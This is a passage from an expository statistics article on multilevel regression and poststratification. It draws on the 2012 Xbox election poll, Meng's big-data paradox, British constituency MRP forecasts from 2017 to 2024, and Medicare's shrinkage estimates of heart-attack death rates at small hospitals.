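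For the national estimate, recording the right variables and having population weights for them mattered more than the choice of method. Gelman and colleagues also tried raking on age, sex, race, education, party and 2008 vote, without a multilevel model. The raked estimates seemed to overstate Obama's support, but they removed the false Romney landslide. The regression estimates were stable once the model included sex, age, state, race and party. Pooling was more useful for the states and small groups, where raking can give a few respondents very large weights.

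The size of the sample also helped. Only 7% of the interviews were with women, but that was still about 52,000. A sample of 1,500 people with the same skew would have had 105 women, very few of them over 65.

Finally, support for Obama was common. In a four-day window of 67,000 interviews, tens of thousands of people chose each candidate. If the outcome were instead a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses, the same number of observations would contain about 67 failures, fewer than the 74 adjustments in the Xbox model. Selection would also matter in a different way. If failures were 20% more likely than other uses to enter the sample, the estimated rate would be about 1.2 per 1,000. That is a tiny error in percentage points but a fifth of the rate itself. (These figures are invented.)

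### The first debate

*The Mythical Swing Voter* (Rothschild, Goel and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up paper, used the same panel to show the effect of leaving out party identification. It covered the days around the first presidential debate on October 3, after which conventional polls showed a sharp fall in Obama's support. The analysis used only the 83,283 panelists who had joined before the debate and had therefore already stated their party.

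When the researchers defined cells only by sex, race, age, education and state, MRP showed Obama losing six points in four days and Romney taking the lead. Adding partisanship reduced the fall to two or three points and kept Obama ahead throughout. Democrats had become much less likely than Republicans to answer the poll during the two weeks after the debate, and in the demographic model this drop in response appeared as a change of opinion.

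The October estimates can't be checked against an election result, but the panel provides more direct evidence because the same people answered before and after the debate. Gelman and colleagues estimated from these repeated answers that only 0.5% of the electorate switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% from Romney to Obama. More people moved between supporting one of the candidates and supporting neither.

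The demographic estimates looked credible at the time because they resembled the telephone polls. Rothschild and colleagues argue that the telephone polls had the same error, because Democrats had stopped answering those too. Agreement between two sources is poor evidence that either is accurate when the same people are missing from both. A larger sample would have measured the false six-point fall more precisely without correcting it.

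Adjusting for partisanship may not have removed all of the error. If the least enthusiastic Democrats stopped answering, the Democrats who remained would still differ from those who left. Rothschild and colleagues treat their estimate of two or three points as an upper limit on the real change, since adjusting for more variables might reduce it further.

### A test after the result

Although the article's title refers to forecasting, the researchers analysed the data after the election. Goel (2013) acknowledges in *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data* that "we did not technically make forecasts", and adds that they didn't cheat. Nothing suggests that they did, but an analyst who knows the result can unintentionally stop adjusting a model once its answer looks right, and this analysis involved choices about variables, cells and the length of the window.

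Some checks make this less worrying. The estimates did not depend much on which variables were included after the first few, and Rothschild and colleagues got nearly identical results with weights from the 2012 exit poll. Still, publishing the model before election day would have provided a stronger test.

The national error of 0.6 points is also a single observation, and a method with a typical error of 2 points will sometimes come that close. The 51 contests provide more evidence, but they are not independent tests, because an error in estimating national opinion affects all of them. The model also used each state's 2008 result. Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with conventional polls and betting markets, but not with a simple forecast that shifts every state's 2008 result by the same amount. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the state-level accuracy came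 from the Xbox responses.

Later studies tried other samples. Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild (2017), in *Non-Representative Surveys*, polled an unrepresentative panel of mobile-phone users every week before the 2016 election. They claim their estimates were at least as accurate as averages of conventional polls. In that election, forecasts based on conventional polls made large errors in the same direction in several decisive states. Goel, Obeng and Rothschild, in a paper also called *Non-Representative Surveys*, ran an opt-in poll on social and political attitudes. According to Gelman and colleagues, such polls on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, can be accurate at a tenth of the cost and time of a telephone survey. Rothschild co-wrote all these studies, so they extend the evidence to new samples but are not independent replications.

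### Meng's argument

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains why a very large sample can be worth so little. Let $R_i$ be 1 if person $i$ is in the sample and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be the share of the population in the sample. The error of the sample average is exactly the covariance between $R$ and the outcome $y$ across the whole population, divided by $f$. Since the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, this becomes

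$$\bar y_{\text{sample}}-\bar y_{\text{population}}=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the outcome. Meng calls $\rho$ the *data defect correlation*. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every sample, random or not, as long as people's recorded answers are true.

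Random sampling keeps $\rho$ at around $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a population of $N$ people. When people select themselves, $\rho$ can be larger, and the bias measured in standard errors grows with $\rho\sqrt{N}$. A few thousand random respondents can therefore describe a country of any size, whereas a self-selected sample becomes more misleading, relative to its apparent precision, as the population grows.

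Meng used a large survey of the 2016 election to estimate the correlation between taking part in the survey and intending to vote for Donald Trump, which was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, an estimate based on 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than one based on a simple random sample of about 400.

A slight difference in participation is enough to produce a correlation this small. For example, half the population might support a candidate, with 0.95% of his supporters and 1.05% of everyone else taking part. His share of the sample would then be 47.5%, an error of 2.5 points. The usual standard error for a random sample of 2.3 million people is about 0.03 points, so the bias would be about 75 times the reported uncertainty. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

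The figure of 400 applies to a simple average, which Wang and colleagues never proposed to use. They wrote five years before Meng, but their paper contains the main points of a reply to him.

A telephone poll with a 9% response rate is not a random sample either. It has its own data defect correlation and also depends on adjustment. Its stated uncertainty is also too small, because published margins of error typically cover only sampling variation, as Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues point out in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, a study of 4,221 polls for 608 state-level elections.

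The other is that good predictors reduce the error. Meng himself says that the quality of a dataset depends on the method of analysis, and applying his identity inside each cell shows how. If every cell had a direct estimate, the error of the poststratified total would be

$$\sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,\rho_j\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f_j}{f_j}}\;\sigma_j$$

Only selection within cells remains. Party identification reduces $\sigma_j$ because the people in each cell mostly agree. It also reduces $\rho_j$ when party explains who responds, as it did after the first debate. (MRP adds some error from shrinkage, which this formula leaves out.)

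This is a good answer to the claim that a biased sample is useless, but it doesn't address Meng's warning about confidence. The sample contains no information about the remaining $\rho_j$, and the intervals from an MRP model are calculated as though it were zero. Wang and colleagues obtained reasonable probabilities of victory only after they widened their bands through calibration, which required a record of how far earlier polls had missed. Someone estimating an AI system's failure rate from conversations that users chose to report would usually have no such record.

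### Opt-in samples in a simulation

In a Californian simulation published in August 2026, Kawano and colleagues tested how much the remaining selection matters. Their models left out income. They set the strength of the selection to match the range of errors that an earlier study had measured in real opt-in surveys. Besides MRP, they tried methods that combine the opt-in sample with the much smaller random one.

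| | Mild selection | Typical selection | Severe selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data defect correlation (size) | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.089 |
| Random sample as accurate as the raw average | 255 people | 64 people | 7 people |
| MRP, opt-in sample only | 3.5 points (77%) | 5.5 points (32%) | 17.5 points (0%) |
| Multilevel model, random sample only | 5.7 points (95%) | 5.7 points (95%) | 5.7 points (95%) |
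| Opt-in sample used as a prior | 3.3 points (90%) | 5.0 points (80%) | 5.7 points (95%) |
| Both samples, with the outcome used to model joining | 2.2 points (95%) | 2.4 points (94%) | 4.0 points (77%) |

The last four rows give the root mean squared error for the 281 areas and, in brackets, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value. Even with mild selection, where MRP was more accurate than the model fitted to the random sample, almost a quarter of its intervals missed the true value.

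When selection was severe, MRP removed almost none of the bias. The raw average for the state was 19 points off, and the typical error of the adjusted area estimates was still 17.5 points. Estimating each cell's chance of inclusion could not help much, because income affected who joined within every cell.

These results are consistent with the Xbox study. The simulated models used age, race, sex and area, so they resemble the Xbox model without partisanship, which was also inaccurate. Analysts with a variable as informative as party identification should get better estimates than those in the MRP row. Without one, they may not be able to tell from the opt-in sample that their estimates are wrong.

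The methods in the last two rows did better because they could check the opt-in sample against a random one. One used the opt-in data as a prior, and gave that prior less influence the more the two samples' regression coefficients differed. With severe selection, it relied almost entirely on the random sample. The other estimated each person's chance of joining the opt-in sample from their age, race, sex and the outcome itself, then weighted people accordingly. It had the lowest error in all three settings, although its intervals were too narrow when selection was severe. Both methods require a random sample that includes the same outcome, and Kawano and colleagues note that people often turn to opt-in data because they don't have one.

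## Constituency forecasts in British elections

The Xbox researchers could check their estimates for small groups only against an exit poll. British general elections provide a stricter test because every constituency publishes its full vote count. Each constituency elects one member of parliament, the candidate with the most votes. Great Britain has 632 constituencies (another 18, in Northern Ireland, have different parties). A pollster who publishes MRP estimates before the vote can measure the error in every constituency once the votes are counted.

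### YouGov's 2017 model

The polling company YouGov published daily estimates for every constituency in the last week of the 2017 campaign. *Model-Based Pre-Election Polling for National and Sub-National Outcomes* (Lauderdale, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) describes the model behind them. The final estimates used 55,707 responses from YouGov's online panel over seven days, or about 88 per constituency. With 88 respondents and evenly divided opinion, a direct estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is too large to call a close seat.

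The researchers fitted the regression separately for England, Scotland and Wales, with up to eight possible outcomes, one for each party or group of parties. Individual-level predictors included age, sex, qualifications, attention to politics, vote in 2015 and vote in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Constituency-level predictors included each party's 2015 share, the Leave vote, region, population density, unemployment, and whether the sitting member was standing again. The regression also included interactions between individual past vote and the parties' local strength, so it could, for example, estimate that former Liberal Democrats were more likely to switch to Labour where Labour was strong.

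As in the Xbox study, the weights had to account for past vote, which the census does not record. Lauderdale and colleagues started with a large government survey, the 2016 Annual Population Survey, and assigned its respondents to constituencies. They used other surveys to fill in a plausible 2015 vote and referendum vote for each respondent. Then they adjusted the weights until each constituency matched its known demographics, its 2015 result and its estimated referendum result.

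They estimated turnout separately because people overstate their own likelihood of voting, using data from 6,449 respondents to the British Election Study after the 2010 and 2015 elections. The formula for a party's vote share has the same form as the formula for Obama's share in the Xbox study, except that each cell's chance of voting replaces its chance of supporting either main candidate.

The model forecast 302 seats for the Conservatives, short of a majority. They won 317 and also fell short, a result that Lauderdale and colleagues report no other published seat forecast had predicted. The model predicted the correct winner in 92.9% of constituencies, including Canterbury and Kensington, which Labour won after decades of Conservative control.

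That percentage overstates the model's skill, because most British seats are safe and therefore easy to predict. The traditional forecasting rule is *uniform national swing*, which adds a party's national change in vote share to its previous share in every constituency. Given the true swings, which nobody knew beforehand, the rule would have called 91.1% to 91.8% of seats correctly, about 7 to 11 fewer seats than the model. According to an article on the LSE blog, Labour and the Conservatives had finished within 10 points of each other in 85 seats in England and Wales in 2015, and YouGov called 68 of these (80%) correctly. Still, the model did better than a forecast that the political scientist Chris Hanretty had built from published polls, which called 86.2% of all seats correctly.

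The stated uncertainty was less successful. In *How YouGov's 2017 General Election model works*, Rivers (2017) told readers to expect the 95% intervals to be wrong in 30 to 40 constituencies. The intervals for the Conservative share missed the result in nearly 90 constituencies (14%), even though the researchers had widened them to allow for errors other than sampling error.

### The 2019 election

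For the December 2019 election, YouGov almost doubled its sample. *MRP Methodology, Tables and Figures* (Lauderdale and Blumenau, 2019) reports 105,612 respondents, an average of 167 per constituency. The table compares YouGov's final seat estimates with the results. The 2019 results come from Forecast UK's *2019 how did we do* (2019).

| | 2017 forecast | 2017 result | 2019 forecast | 2019 result |
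|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 302 | 317 | 339 | 365 |
| Labour | 269 | 262 | 231 | 203 |
| Liberal Democrat | 12 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Scottish National Party | 44 | 35 | 41 | 48 |
| Plaid Cymru (Wales) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The larger sample did not reduce the errors. The Conservative seat total was just below the top of YouGov's 95% interval of 311 to 367, and Labour's was below its interval of 206 to 256. Two other MRP forecasts also underestimated the Conservatives. Datapraxis forecast 344 seats for them, and Focaldata, working with the campaign group Best for Britain, forecast 337.

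Applying uniform swing to an average of ordinary polls gave 345 Conservative and 224 Labour seats, closer to the result for both parties than YouGov's forecast. Fisher, Kenny and Shorrocks (2024) found that the better 2019 forecasts generally had more accurate national vote shares and made seat projections fairly close to uniform change.

### Disagreement in 2024

By 2024 many companies were using MRP. The forecasts in the table below come from the British Polling Council's *The Performance of the Polls in the 2024 General Election*, which covers members' MRP projections with fieldwork in the last five days of the campaign. The final column is an independent count from Inglesby's *Evaluating Predictions for the General Election*.

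| | Respondents | Conservative seats | Labour seats | Seats called correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 42,758 | 102 | 431 | 90.8% |
| More in Common | 13,556 | 126 | 430 | 86.8% |
| JL Partners | 16,334 | 111 | 442 | 85.6% |
| Survation | 34,558 | 68 | 470 | 84.2% |
| Focaldata | 36,726 | 108 | 444 | 87.3% |
| Stonehaven | 14,400 | 115 | 420 | – |
| Electoral Calculus | 19,393 | 78 | 453 | 80.5% |
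| **Result** | | **121** | **411** | |

Rosenbaum reports in *Election prediction models* that Savanta's MRP poll, which is not in the Council's list, had Labour on 516 seats. All these forecasts correctly pointed to a Labour landslide, but they differed by almost 100 seats on its size. Sample size doesn't explain the ranking. More in Common came within 5 seats of the Conservative total with 13,556 respondents, while Survation missed it by 53 with 34,558.

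Much of the disagreement came from the national vote shares. Focaldata's *Bi_Focal #17* (2024) compared the four MRP polls published by mid-June, whose Conservative seat totals ranged from about 50 to 180. Focaldata recalculated the totals, keeping each model's national vote share but applying the same pattern of Conservative losses across constituencies to every model. The gap between More in Common and Electoral Calculus then grew to 129 seats.

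Survation's error had the same cause. Hanretty (2024), who worked on the model, published *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* the day after the election. He reports that the model forecast a Labour share of 40.7%, with an interval of 38% to 43%, but the actual share was 34.7%. He had considered it almost impossible for Labour to win fewer seats than the 418 it won in 1997. When he reweighted the survey responses to match each party's true national share and ran the model again, it gave Labour 406 seats and the Conservatives 113, close to the result. He made this correction knowing the result, but it suggests that the model's way of turning votes into seats was sound on average.

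All 18 final polls in the Council's list overstated Labour's national share. As with the telephone polls after the first Obama–Romney debate, agreement between the polls hid a shared error. YouGov (2024) later found that support had moved away from Labour in the last days and that its sample contained too few people who did not vote. Focaldata's *Review into our performance at the 2024 UK general election* (2025) attributes the error to another form of selection, in which people who follow politics closely were more likely both to answer surveys and to support Labour.

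Pollsters also differed in how they treated undecided voters. These voters were much more likely than others to have voted Conservative in 2019, as More in Common's *General Election 2024* explains, so discarding them removed potential Conservatives from the sample. In Focaldata's ordinary polling, pressing undecided voters for an answer and modelling turnout cut Labour's estimated lead from 19 points to 16, compared with an actual lead of about 10.

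### Compressed differences between constituencies

The other major modelling choice concerned where the Conservatives would lose votes. Polls before the election showed their share of the vote falling from 45% to 21%. Under *uniform swing*, their share would drop by 24 points in every constituency, so 60% would become 36% and 30% would become 6%. Under *proportional swing*, in which a party loses the same fraction of its vote everywhere, 60% would become 28% and 30% would become 14%. Proportional swing therefore narrows the gap between the party's strong and weak areas, and the party loses many of its safest seats.

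MRP models tend to produce proportional losses, meaning that a party loses more points where it was stronger. Fisher and Dibden (2024) explain in *Breaking the swingometer* that past vote is such a strong predictor that the model is, in effect, a table of how each party's former supporters now intend to vote. Suppose, hypothetically, that 45% of former Conservatives stay loyal and the party gains no other voters. If the model applies that rate everywhere, a 30-point gap in Conservative vote share between two constituencies shrinks to 13.5 points. Detecting higher loyalty in Conservative strongholds requires an interaction between past vote and place, and a lot of data.

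Lauderdale and colleagues measured this *attenuation* in 2017. For every extra point of Conservative lead over Labour in the results, the predicted lead rose by only 0.80 points. The figure was 0.79 for American states in 2016 and 0.75 for the referendum, for which no earlier vote on the same question was available as a predictor. Some narrowing is normal, since a best guess from limited information varies less than the outcome. Lauderdale and colleagues attributed the narrowing both to shrinkage and to people in one-sided places voting differently from similar people elsewhere, even those with the same past vote.

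The survey answers themselves may contribute to the compression. In *Why is the MRP so variable*, Hanretty (2024) fitted the same very simple model to successive waves of the British Election Study. In early 2014, more than a year before an election, each extra point of past Liberal Democrat support in a constituency added only a third of a point to the party's predicted share. Just before the 2017 election, it added close to one point. Hanretty attributes the difference to voters learning which parties can win locally only once the campaign starts. Because the model's specification had not changed, the compression in this case came from what people told pollsters.

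Compression is not simple to correct because elections don't always follow uniform swing. Among the past collapses in party support that Fisher and Dibden examined, the Conservative losses of 1997 were mostly uniform, while Labour's in Scotland in 2015 were proportional and left it with one seat. In 2024 uniform swing was arithmetically impossible in 102 constituencies, where the Conservatives had less than the 24% they stood to lose. Shortly before the vote, uniform swing implied about 190 Conservative seats, while the MRP polls averaged fewer than 100. The Conservatives won 121, which was closer to the MRP polls.

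### Unwinding

YouGov responded with a correction it called "unwinding". According to YouGov (2024), the algorithm estimates from past elections how widely each party's share typically varies between constituencies, then adjusts the constituency shares in the model's posterior to match that spread more closely.

In a simplified, invented example, a model gives a party an average of 24% across constituencies with a standard deviation of 8 points, but past elections suggest that a standard deviation of 12 points is normal at that level of support. Multiplying every constituency's distance from the average by 1.5 raises the party's forecast from 36% to 42% in one seat and lowers it from 16% to 12% in another. The national share stays the same, but the party is forecast to hold more of its strongholds.

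Such a correction can change a forecast substantially. Focaldata disclosed that the one it also used in its final forecast altered the Conservative total by around 40 seats. If it raised the total, as its purpose implies, the uncorrected figure was near 70, about the same as Survation's. Survation made no correction. Hanretty explained on his blog before the vote that its earlier models had predicted seat totals reasonably well without one.

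YouGov says unwinding helped it correctly predict Conservative wins in Huntingdon, Broxbourne, and Hereford and South Herefordshire. Hanretty is sceptical. Once he had given his model the true national shares, he saw no compression for the three largest parties, though it remained for Reform UK and the Greens. The model's constituency shares were also much more accurate than uniform swing, with a root mean squared error of 5.1 points against 7.1. He therefore sees no reason to push estimates towards uniform swing. He suspects that doing so partly hid the bias in other companies' samples, which had too few Conservatives, because the correction gave the party extra seats.

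This explains the seat totals well but not the constituency errors. Supplying the true national shares reduced Survation's error by only about 8%, from 5.55 points to 5.08. On Inglesby's measure, YouGov's error was a third lower than Survation's (3.2 points against 4.8), although YouGov had also overstated Labour by 4 points nationally. Something besides the national shares made YouGov's constituency estimates better. Unwinding may be the reason, but the two companies also had different samples and predictors, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

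Focaldata objected that unwinding relies on historical patterns, which may not hold. It has since adopted a method it calls "regradienting", which estimates the spread from the survey data instead. On the 2024 data, this brought the spread closer to the actual result for five of the seven main parties. But Focaldata developed and judged the method on the same election, so the next election will be a better test.

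### Local departures

Moving all the estimates further from the average does little to correct the estimate for a constituency that the model has misjudged. Lauderdale (2019) warned in *Professor Ben Lauderdale, co-creator of YouGov's MRP model, explains how it works* that the largest errors were likely in places with very unusual voting patterns, such as those with a prominent independent candidate or a new local contest between parties.

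The Conservatives won North Shropshire at the 2019 general election, but the Liberal Democrats took it at a by-election two years later. Survation's 2024 model used population weights based on the 2019 vote, so it treated the constituency as a Conservative area with few Liberal Democrats. Hanretty reports an error of 20 points there, compared with 5.8 in Aldershot, on a measure that combines the errors for all parties in a seat. Only Blackburn, which had a strong independent candidate, had a larger error.

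Survation had an average of about 55 respondents per constituency, too few to correct such an estimate. In a hypothetical constituency, the predictors put the Liberal Democrats on 15%, but 45% of the 55 local respondents support them. If constituencies typically lie 4 points from their predictions, partial pooling gives an estimate of about 23%. The by-election was public knowledge and would have been an excellent predictor for the seat where it was held. But few constituencies had held one, so the model would have had little data to estimate its effect.

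In Harrow East, the cells may have been too broad. The constituency has a large Hindu population, and the Conservatives increased their majority there while losing heavily elsewhere. According to the newsletter The Week in Polls, 12 of 13 forecasting models, not all of them MRP, wrongly predicted that the party would lose the seat. YouGov's was the exception, but the company's review found that it too would probably have done better in some key seats with finer ethnic categories. The model had a single category for Asian voters, and YouGov has since separated Indian voters from Pakistani and Bangladeshi voters. A single adjustment for a broad category averages over groups whose votes may be shifting in different directions, and that average can be badly wrong where one group is concentrated.

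Local contests of this kind matter more as the vote splits between more parties. The Electoral Reform Society's *A System Out of Step* reports that a YouGov MRP poll from shortly after the May 2025 local elections projected that Reform UK would win 41.7% of seats with 26% of the vote, and that a record number of MPs would be elected on small shares. Only a general election can test that projection. The British Polling Council's *Polling Lessons from 2024* says that the next one, expected in 2028 or 2029, may be even harder for MRP because so many seats could be won by very narrow margins.

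## Heart-attack deaths in small American hospitals

A small hospital treats too few heart-attack patients for its record to establish its true death rate, so an estimate of that rate cannot be checked the way British pollsters can check their constituency estimates against election results. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, still publishes heart-attack death rates for individual hospitals. Its model pulled the estimates for small hospitals almost all the way to the national average, although small hospitals as a group had clearly higher death rates.

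### Medicare's model

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) published the estimates on its Hospital Compare website. For heart attacks, the site used the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission, which is about 15% nationally.

Many hospitals treat few heart attacks. *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization* gives a median of 40 eligible cases per hospital for the three years from July 2009 to June 2012. A quarter of hospitals had 10 or fewer. If a hospital's true death rate is 15%, a direct estimate from 10 patients has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and about one in five such hospitals would record no deaths by chance.

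CMS dealt with this noise by using a *random-effects* logistic regression, which is the regression half of MRP with hospitals as the cells:

$$\Pr(\text{patient } i \text{ in hospital } h \text{ dies}) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}(\alpha_h + x_i'\beta), \qquad \alpha_h \sim N(\mu,\sigma^2)$$

Here $x_i$ contains the patient's age, medical history and other risk factors, and $\alpha_h$ is the hospital's effect on the risk of death. All the hospital effects come from one normal distribution with mean $\mu$, however many patients a hospital treats. Under the usual shrinkage formula, a hospital with little data therefore gets an estimated effect very close to $\mu$.

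CMS then adjusted for how ill each hospital's patients were. It divided the death rate the model predicted for those patients at their own hospital by the rate it predicted for the same patients at a hospital with an average effect, and multiplied the ratio by the national rate. Suppose a small hospital's patients are old and ill, and the model predicts a death rate of 22% for them at an average hospital and, after shrinkage, 22.4% at their own. If the national rate is 15%, the hospital's standardised rate is 22.4 / 22 × 15%, or about 15.3%.

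Hospital Compare called a hospital better or worse than the national rate only if its whole 95% interval lay on one side of that rate (CMS, *What do the mortality categories show?*). In 2008 it classed nine of 4,311 hospitals as better, none as worse, and the other 4,302 as no different from the national rate (American Medical News, 2008). CMS said it wanted a high degree of certainty before marking any hospital as an outlier, partly to let hospitals get used to the measures (*Why are death (mortality) rates for hospitals not shown in Hospital Compare?*).

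This strict rule would have put most small hospitals in the middle category under any method, because an interval based on ten patients is wide. The nearly empty outer categories therefore don't prove that the model was bad. But the model's estimates for small hospitals were close to the national rate, and the evidence from those hospitals as a group contradicted them.

### The case for shrinkage

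Publishing raw rates would have misled patients in a different way. In *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality*, Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer (2010) used national Medicare data on three operations to rank hospitals by their risk-adjusted death rates in 2003 and 2004, once without shrinkage and once with it. They then looked at deaths in the next two years.

The two rankings differed most for pancreatic surgery, which is so rare that the median hospital had performed it on only three Medicare patients in two years. In the later period, 7.6% of patients died in the fifth of hospitals that ranked best without shrinkage, compared with 2.7% in the fifth that ranked best with it.

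The unshrunk ranking did badly because 403 of the 428 hospitals in its top group had recorded no deaths, and many of them had treated very few patients. Shrinkage moved all but 16 of the 403 to the middle of the ranking. For repairs of the abdominal aorta, the top group's later death rate was 4.0% when hospitals were ranked without shrinkage and 3.2% when they were ranked with it. Shrinkage made little difference for coronary bypass surgery, where hospitals averaged 267 cases, except among the hospitals with the fewest cases.

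Dimick and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats every hospital as average until enough data show otherwise. Their result for the best hospitals may also partly reflect size. A hospital needs a fair number of patients to stay in the top group after shrinkage, so that group probably consists mostly of busier hospitals, which tend to have lower death rates anyway. The results support using shrinkage to choose a good hospital, but not to find a dangerous one. The bottom fifth had about the same later death rate with or without shrinkage, and only 6 of the 208 hospitals that looked worst without it moved towards the middle when it was applied.

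No method can get much information from very few patients. Cardiovascular Business describes a simulation based on heart-attack patients in Ontario, in which report cards classified at least 70% of hospitals correctly only when each hospital had more than 300 cases.

### Informative cell size

Shrinkage pulls estimates towards a value, and Medicare used the same value for every hospital. Its model reported average risk at small hospitals. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* that this was a mistake. One small hospital has too little data to reveal the error, but there is plenty of data to show it when small hospitals are combined.

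Many earlier studies had found higher death rates at hospitals that treat few patients, even after adjusting for risk factors. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) found the same pattern in 734,972 hospital stays for heart attacks, but above a certain number of patients, treating more was no longer associated with lower mortality. Normand had also helped develop Medicare's model.

Statisticians call this situation *informative cell size*, meaning that the amount of data in a cell is related to the cell's true rate. A model with one common centre for all cells assumes no such relation. If the assumption is right, shrinkage makes some small hospitals look too good and others too bad, and these errors cancel out on average. If small hospitals have higher death rates, shrinkage makes most of them look too good.

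To see how large the errors can be, consider all hospitals with $n$ patients. Let $m_n$ be their true average rate, $m$ the common value towards which the model shrinks every hospital, and $w_n$ the weight on a hospital's own data. The average error of their estimates is

$$(1-w_n)\,(m-m_n)$$

The error is largest for the smallest hospitals, because their estimates give the least weight to their own data and their true average is furthest from the common value. For large hospitals, the error is small even if the common value is wrong for them, because their estimates depend mostly on their own data.

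In an invented example, 1,000 hospitals treat 10 patients each and have an average death rate of 20%, while the model shrinks their estimates towards 15% and uses a between-hospital standard deviation of 2 points. The sampling variance of each direct estimate is about 160 squared points, so a hospital's own data get a weight of 4 / (4 + 160), or about 0.02. The model's estimates average 15.1%, which implies about 1,510 deaths among the 10,000 patients, but about 2,000 die. Chance would typically move the total by only about 40 deaths, so the hospitals' combined data clearly contradict the model, even though no single hospital's data do.

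Adding another thousand small hospitals to this example would not correct the estimates. The model would still give each small hospital's data a weight of 0.02, and the common value would rise little because a random-effects model estimates it mainly from cells with precise data. With the same between-hospital standard deviation, one hospital with 1,000 patients has about 30 times as much influence on the common value as one with 10. The small hospitals' estimates therefore shrink towards a value that comes largely from the big hospitals.

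Hospital size helps to predict the death rate even if the link is not causal. Staff at busy hospitals may get better with practice, or patients may choose hospitals that are already good. In either case, a model that omits size will be wrong about small hospitals on average. The same could happen with an AI system that fails more often in rarely used languages, if the model omits how much each language is used.

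Some statisticians defend shrinkage by citing *Stein's paradox*, the theorem that shrinking three or more estimates together reduces their total expected error. George and colleagues reply that the theorem covers a very special situation and does not make shrinkage safe in general. Even where it holds, the total error can fall while the estimates for one group get worse.

In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (2010), Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues tested Medicare's model for this problem, using data on 208,157 heart-attack patients in 3,629 hospitals. They compared its estimates with those from an ordinary logistic regression, which did not pull the hospitals' estimates toward one another. Medicare's model significantly underestimated the average death rate in small hospitals. Silber and colleagues then added each hospital's number of heart-attack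 patients as a predictor, which significantly improved the predictions. They also fitted a version with more hospital characteristics.

### Checking the predictions for groups

George and colleagues, including Silber and Rosenbaum, repeated the test with newer data and a wider range of models. They used 377,615 heart-attack cases from 4,289 hospitals between July 2009 and December 2011, fitting the models to the first two years and testing them on the last six months.

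Their simplest revision changed only the centre of the distribution of hospital effects:

$$\alpha_h \sim N\big(\gamma_0+\gamma_1\log(\text{volume}_h+1),\ \sigma^2\big)$$

Volume here means the hospital's number of Medicare heart-attack admissions over three years. It is a cell-level predictor, like a state's past vote in an election model. If $\gamma_1$ is zero, the formula reduces to Medicare's model, so the researchers could use the data to test whether volume mattered. The estimate was −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096. For a patient with a 15% risk of death, a tenfold increase in hospital volume would correspond to a risk of about 12%.

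A more flexible version replaced the straight line with a curve and let the spread of hospital effects depend on volume. The fitted spread was wider among small hospitals, so it was wrong to assume that all hospitals had the same spread, as well as the same average. The largest model added the numbers of nurses and trainee doctors per bed, and whether the hospital could perform procedures such as inserting stents. It also let the advantage of large hospitals vary with a patient's age, and the advantage was greater for younger Medicare patients.

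All three revisions predicted the later deaths better than Medicare's model. Even the simplest gave the observed outcomes a probability about 900 billion times as high as Medicare's model did. That ratio is the product of the gains across more than 50,000 patients, and the average gain per patient was tiny. A model can be badly wrong about small hospitals without losing much overall accuracy, because few patients go to them.

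George and colleagues therefore checked *calibration*, meaning whether the predictions for a group match its outcomes. They compared the fifth of hospitals with the fewest cases (at most 23 in three years) to the fifth with the most (at least 467). In the six test months, 1,302 patients went to the small hospitals and 50,278 to the large ones.

The raw death rates were 28.3% at small hospitals and 12.4% at large ones. Much of the gap reflects differences between the patients. Those at small hospitals were 84 years old on average, compared with 78 at large hospitals, and more of them had dementia or a history of pneumonia.

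To make a fairer comparison, the researchers matched each patient at a small hospital to five similar patients at large ones. Of the matched patients, 19.8% died. About half of the raw gap of 16 points disappeared, leaving a difference of 8.5 points. The researchers then used each model to predict the deaths of the same patients:

| | Small hospitals | Matched patients at large hospitals | All patients at large hospitals |
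|---|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% | 12.4% |
| Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% | 12.7% |
| Volume as a straight line | 28.4% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Volume as a curve, with varying spread | 29.7% | 20.8% | 12.4% |
| Curve plus staffing, procedures and age | 29.6% | 21.0% | 12.4% |

Medicare's model accounted for patients' age and illnesses, so it correctly predicted higher death rates at small hospitals. But it attributed almost all of the excess to the patients, predicting a difference of only 1.5 points between the matched groups. It predicted about 301 deaths at the small hospitals, but 369 patients died, a gap of about four times the standard error for a group of this size. Small hospitals averaged fewer than two test patients each, so the gap could be detected only by combining their data.

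The simplest revision was the most accurate for small hospitals, although the more complex ones predicted deaths better over the whole test sample. Overall accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration in a particular group, so someone worried about small groups needs to check both.

The matching could use only characteristics in Medicare's records. If small hospitals tend to treat patients who are sicker in ways the records don't show, part of the 8.5-point difference is due to the patients rather than the hospitals. George and colleagues point out that this problem affects both their models and the matched comparison, so both could be wrong about how much safer a large hospital is, even if they agree. The comparison still shows that Medicare's model did not fit the data.

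### Reporting the revised estimates

Silber and colleagues had warned that adding volume to the model requires care in reporting the results. In an invented example, a small hospital's patients have a predicted death rate of 20%, compared with 15% for the same patients at an average hospital. The ratio is 1.33, which marks the hospital as worse than average. If the comparison hospital is also small, its predicted rate is also 20%, and the ratio falls to 1. The prediction for the hospital should therefore use its volume, but the standard of comparison should not, or the published ratio will hide the difference that the model found.

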